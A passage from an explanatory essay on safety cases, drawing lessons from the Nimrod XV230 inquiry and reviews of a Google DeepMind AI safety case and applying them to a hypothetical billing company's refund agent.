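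### The Nimrod objection

The best-known criticism of safety cases followed the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in a passage quoted by the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The safety case took nearly four years to produce, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

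Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports the inquiry's finding that the work became a "tick box" exercise. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the wider failings of military safety cases, including routine outsourcing, too little input from operators, prior assumptions of safety and "audits of process only". The inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

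The billing company could easily repeat these mistakes. It might hire a consultant to attach its SOC 2 report, PCI DSS attestation and HIPAA risk analysis to a top claim that management had already approved. If no clinic had complained for a year, everyone involved might assume the agent was safe anyway. The volume of audit evidence makes this failure more likely, because a reader may not notice that 200 pages on access control contain nothing about wrong refunds.

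The usual reply is to have independent reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues did this for the Google DeepMind case and found problems that materially affected what it could support. For example, the case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition. They also found that the claim about human oversight rested on an intuitive comparison with employees, without the threat modelling that the developer had cited. A reviewer of the billing case would need to be independent of the company and able to stop a release. The reviewer could also write a counter-case that makes the best argument that the agent should not pay refunds at all.

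After Nimrod, defence and nuclear organisations kept using safety cases and tried to write better ones. The UK Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC*, has a chapter on common pitfalls, and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation revised its inspection guide to include the inquiry's lessons. It is hard to establish whether safety cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective but that there is little empirical evidence. Feakins (2026) argues in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers could improve their safety cases by borrowing established methods from other safety-critical fields.

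Cost is a more practical objection. One round of review of Google DeepMind's case took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. Consultants' fees for a second Nimrod safety case exceeded £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. A billing company can't spend anything like that on an agent that pays $60 refunds, and it shouldn't, because Haddon-Cave's list of failings also includes disproportionate effort. The refund half of the case could be a few pages, because the caps keep the worst loss small and the audits already cover most of the sub-claims. The company should spend most of the effort on disclosures.

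The figures in a safety case can also look more precise than they are. In one illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. No developer could measure that probability. The billing company's "one in 100,000" is more modest, but it also depends on unmeasured assumptions about shared accounts and misfiled letters. Barrett and colleagues described the strength of evidence in words such as "weak" and "moderate" because numerical estimates would have been too subjective. The billing company could do the same for its assumptions and keep exact figures for what it has counted, such as nine errors in 1,800 refunds.

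Stating doubts in a safety case helps counter overconfidence and false precision, provided that someone acts on them. Google DeepMind listed several weaknesses in its own case, but Barrett and colleagues found no estimate of the risk those weaknesses left and no explanation of why that risk was acceptable. For each doubt, the billing company should name a person who accepted the remaining risk and an event that would require that decision to be reviewed.

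Suppose that four months into the case, the agent shows a father the charges for his adult daughter's treatment. The software that separates shared accounts, which the case relied on, has failed. The top claim may still hold, because one disclosure in 160,000 conversations is consistent with a rate below one in 100,000. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected training runs when a new finding may invalidate the safety case. The billing company should likewise take the agent off shared accounts that day, and put it back only after engineers have found the fault and a reviewer has accepted the revised argument.
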